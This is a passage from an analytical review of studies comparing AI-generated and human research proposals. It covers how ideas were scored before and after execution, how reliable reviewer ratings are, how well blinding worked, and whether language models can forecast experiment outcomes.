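The executors made about three changes per idea to both human and machine ideas, such as using newer models or different data. In six machine ideas, but no human ones, they replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of the six had proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages, which excited a reviewer in the first study. The executed project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. When Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas, the scores of machine ideas still fell significantly more than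 those of human ideas.

In their comments before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and scored the idea accordingly, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". After execution, almost all reviewers discussed the results. One justified a low score by writing that the method "does not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach". They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which first-round reviewers had rarely mentioned.

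This explains the lower effectiveness scores better than the lower novelty scores, since testing a method does not make it less new. A finished paper may make it easier to see that an unusual-sounding method closely resembles an existing one. If so, some of the machine's original lead in novelty came from ideas that sounded newer than they were, even though all the proposals had been rewritten in the same style.

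### Whether execution is a fair test

*IdeaScientist* (2026) raises the main objection, which is that an idea's outcome depends on both its quality and the skill of whoever carries it out. A good idea may fail because a programmer implements it carelessly. In addition, the first reviewers judged a plan, while the later ones judged a paper with results.

Random assignment removes much of the concern about skill. Good and bad executors were equally likely to get a human or a machine idea, so skill adds noise to the scores but does not favour either source on average. The later reviewers also gave projects from the two sources nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the idea (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and the same score for code quality (3.58 out of 5).

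With only 43 executors, the groups can still differ by chance. Those given human ideas worked an average of 113 hours, compared with 94 for those given machine ideas, which may have helped the human ideas. The machine ideas may have benefited from executors who were slightly more familiar with their topics.

The reviewers judged different things in the two rounds. If they were simply harsher towards finished papers, scores for the human ideas should have fallen as much as scores for the machine ideas, but on three of the four scales they fell by almost nothing. Reviewers probably gave more weight to results the second time, which makes the later scores more useful for deciding which research to fund, because the purpose of a proposal is to produce good results.

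The objection is stronger for individual ideas. Each idea had one executor, so a poor result could be due to either the idea or the executor. Having two or three teams execute each idea would help separate these causes, but executors' pay cost about $2,700 per project, compared with $25 for a review in the first study.

A program can carry out ideas more cheaply than people can, and with the same skill each time. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent carry out machine-learning ideas from two idea-generating systems. AI judges had rated the first system's ideas as less feasible than the second's, but the first system won more of its comparisons with other entries, 75% against 56% on one set of tasks and 65% against 54% on another. This hints that the feasibility ratings were poor predictions, but it does not test them, because the judges rated different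 ideas from the ones the agent carried out.

### How much the first ratings could have predicted

If the first ratings were valid, ideas that scored high before execution should also have scored high afterwards. Si and colleagues tested this separately for machine and human ideas and found little evidence of it. For machine ideas, the correlations between the two sets of scores were −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. For human ideas, they were −0.08, 0.21, 0.02 and 0.16, in the same order. None of these was significant, because with so few ideas a correlation would have to exceed about 0.40 in size for machine ideas or 0.46 for human ideas.

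Low correlations can also come from unreliable ratings. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues reanalysed 98 of the original proposals, 49 by people and 49 by the machine, to measure how much the reviewers agreed. Most had only two reviews, and none had more than four. The researchers randomly split each proposal's reviews into two groups 2,000 times and correlated the groups' scores. They then used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set of reviews.

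| Score | Average correlation between halves | Estimated reliability of all reviews | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.262 | 0.415 | 0.113 to 0.605 |
| Feasibility | 0.123 | 0.219 | −0.172 to 0.472 |

Yu and colleagues call the estimates approximate because the halves were often unequal and the number of reviews varied. The intervals are also very wide, and the one for feasibility includes zero. By the same formula, novelty ratings would need seven or eight reviewers per idea to reach the conventional reliability of 0.70.

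Random error matters much more here than in the comparison of poets' and students' ratings of poems, where correcting for it raised the correlation only from 0.22 to about 0.25. If the real novelty of a proposal perfectly predicted the real novelty of the finished project, and the later scores had a reliability of 0.70, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores would be only √(0.415 × 0.70), or about 0.54. A true correlation of 0.60 would appear as about 0.32. With only 19 or 24 ideas, the observed correlations near zero are compatible with an expected correlation of 0.32. The results therefore show that two or three reviews are a weak basis for choosing one proposal over another, but they do not prove that the experts' ratings were worthless.

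### Expert ratings of proposals in 2026

More recent studies have compared other kinds of proposal without carrying them out. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six language models wrote proposals in four areas of AI research, using only papers published up to 2025. Eleven experienced reviewers judged 96 of these proposals and 96 real papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

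| Score | 2026 papers | Machine proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 |

The machine proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, which fits the pattern in the execution study. But the comparison favored the human work, because it consisted of finished papers and researchers seldom write up ideas that fail. Reviewers also saw each paper's abstract, where authors usually report how well the method worked, so they may have been rating a known result for the papers but making a prediction for the proposals.

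The blinding did not work well either. Reviewers guessed that an AI had written the work in 86% of reviews of machine proposals and 39% of reviews of the human papers, so attribution bias could have lowered the machine proposals' scores. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the machine-written physics proposals and 72% of the human ones.

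Average scores also differed widely between models. Llama 4 Scout's proposals averaged 22.5 overall and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. DeepSeek's proposals outscored the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on feasibility or expected success. Each model supplied only 16 proposals, and most of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems of 2026.

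In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2026), 35 student teams, some working with AI and some without, wrote one-page proposals and revised them a week later. Reviewers scored the resulting 36 AI-assisted and 34 purely human proposals from 1 to 5.

The AI-assisted proposals scored 0.04 points higher overall, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40, so a real difference of about a third of a point in either direction is possible. That is nearly twice the average gain from revision, which was 0.18 points (0.07 to 0.30). A bigger problem is that teams with and without AI worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases. If one group had questions that were easier to write good proposals for, that could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of AI.

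Individual reviewers' scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of the whole panel, but that average included each reviewer's own score, which makes agreement look better than it was. The comparison between the two groups of proposals also depended on the judge, because GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher across all six ratings, while the human reviewers' averages for the two groups were the same. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there is no way to tell from the study which judge was closer to the truth.

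### Forecasts that can be checked

Another way to test judges is to ask them for a specific prediction and then run the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a language-model system that predicted the results of AI research better than human experts. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five newer models predicted how much each idea would change a program's score on a task. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49), while those from two of the others explained very little. The models were better at predicting whether an idea would help or hurt than at identifying the ideas with large effects.

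These forecasts cover only whether an idea improves a measured result, not its originality or wider importance. But they suggest that a description of an idea can help predict how it will turn out, even if reviewers' general scores capture little of that information. Researchers could ask expert reviewers for similar forecasts alongside their ratings. Unlike a score for excitement, a forecast that a new method will beat the standard one by two percentage points can be tested by experiment.
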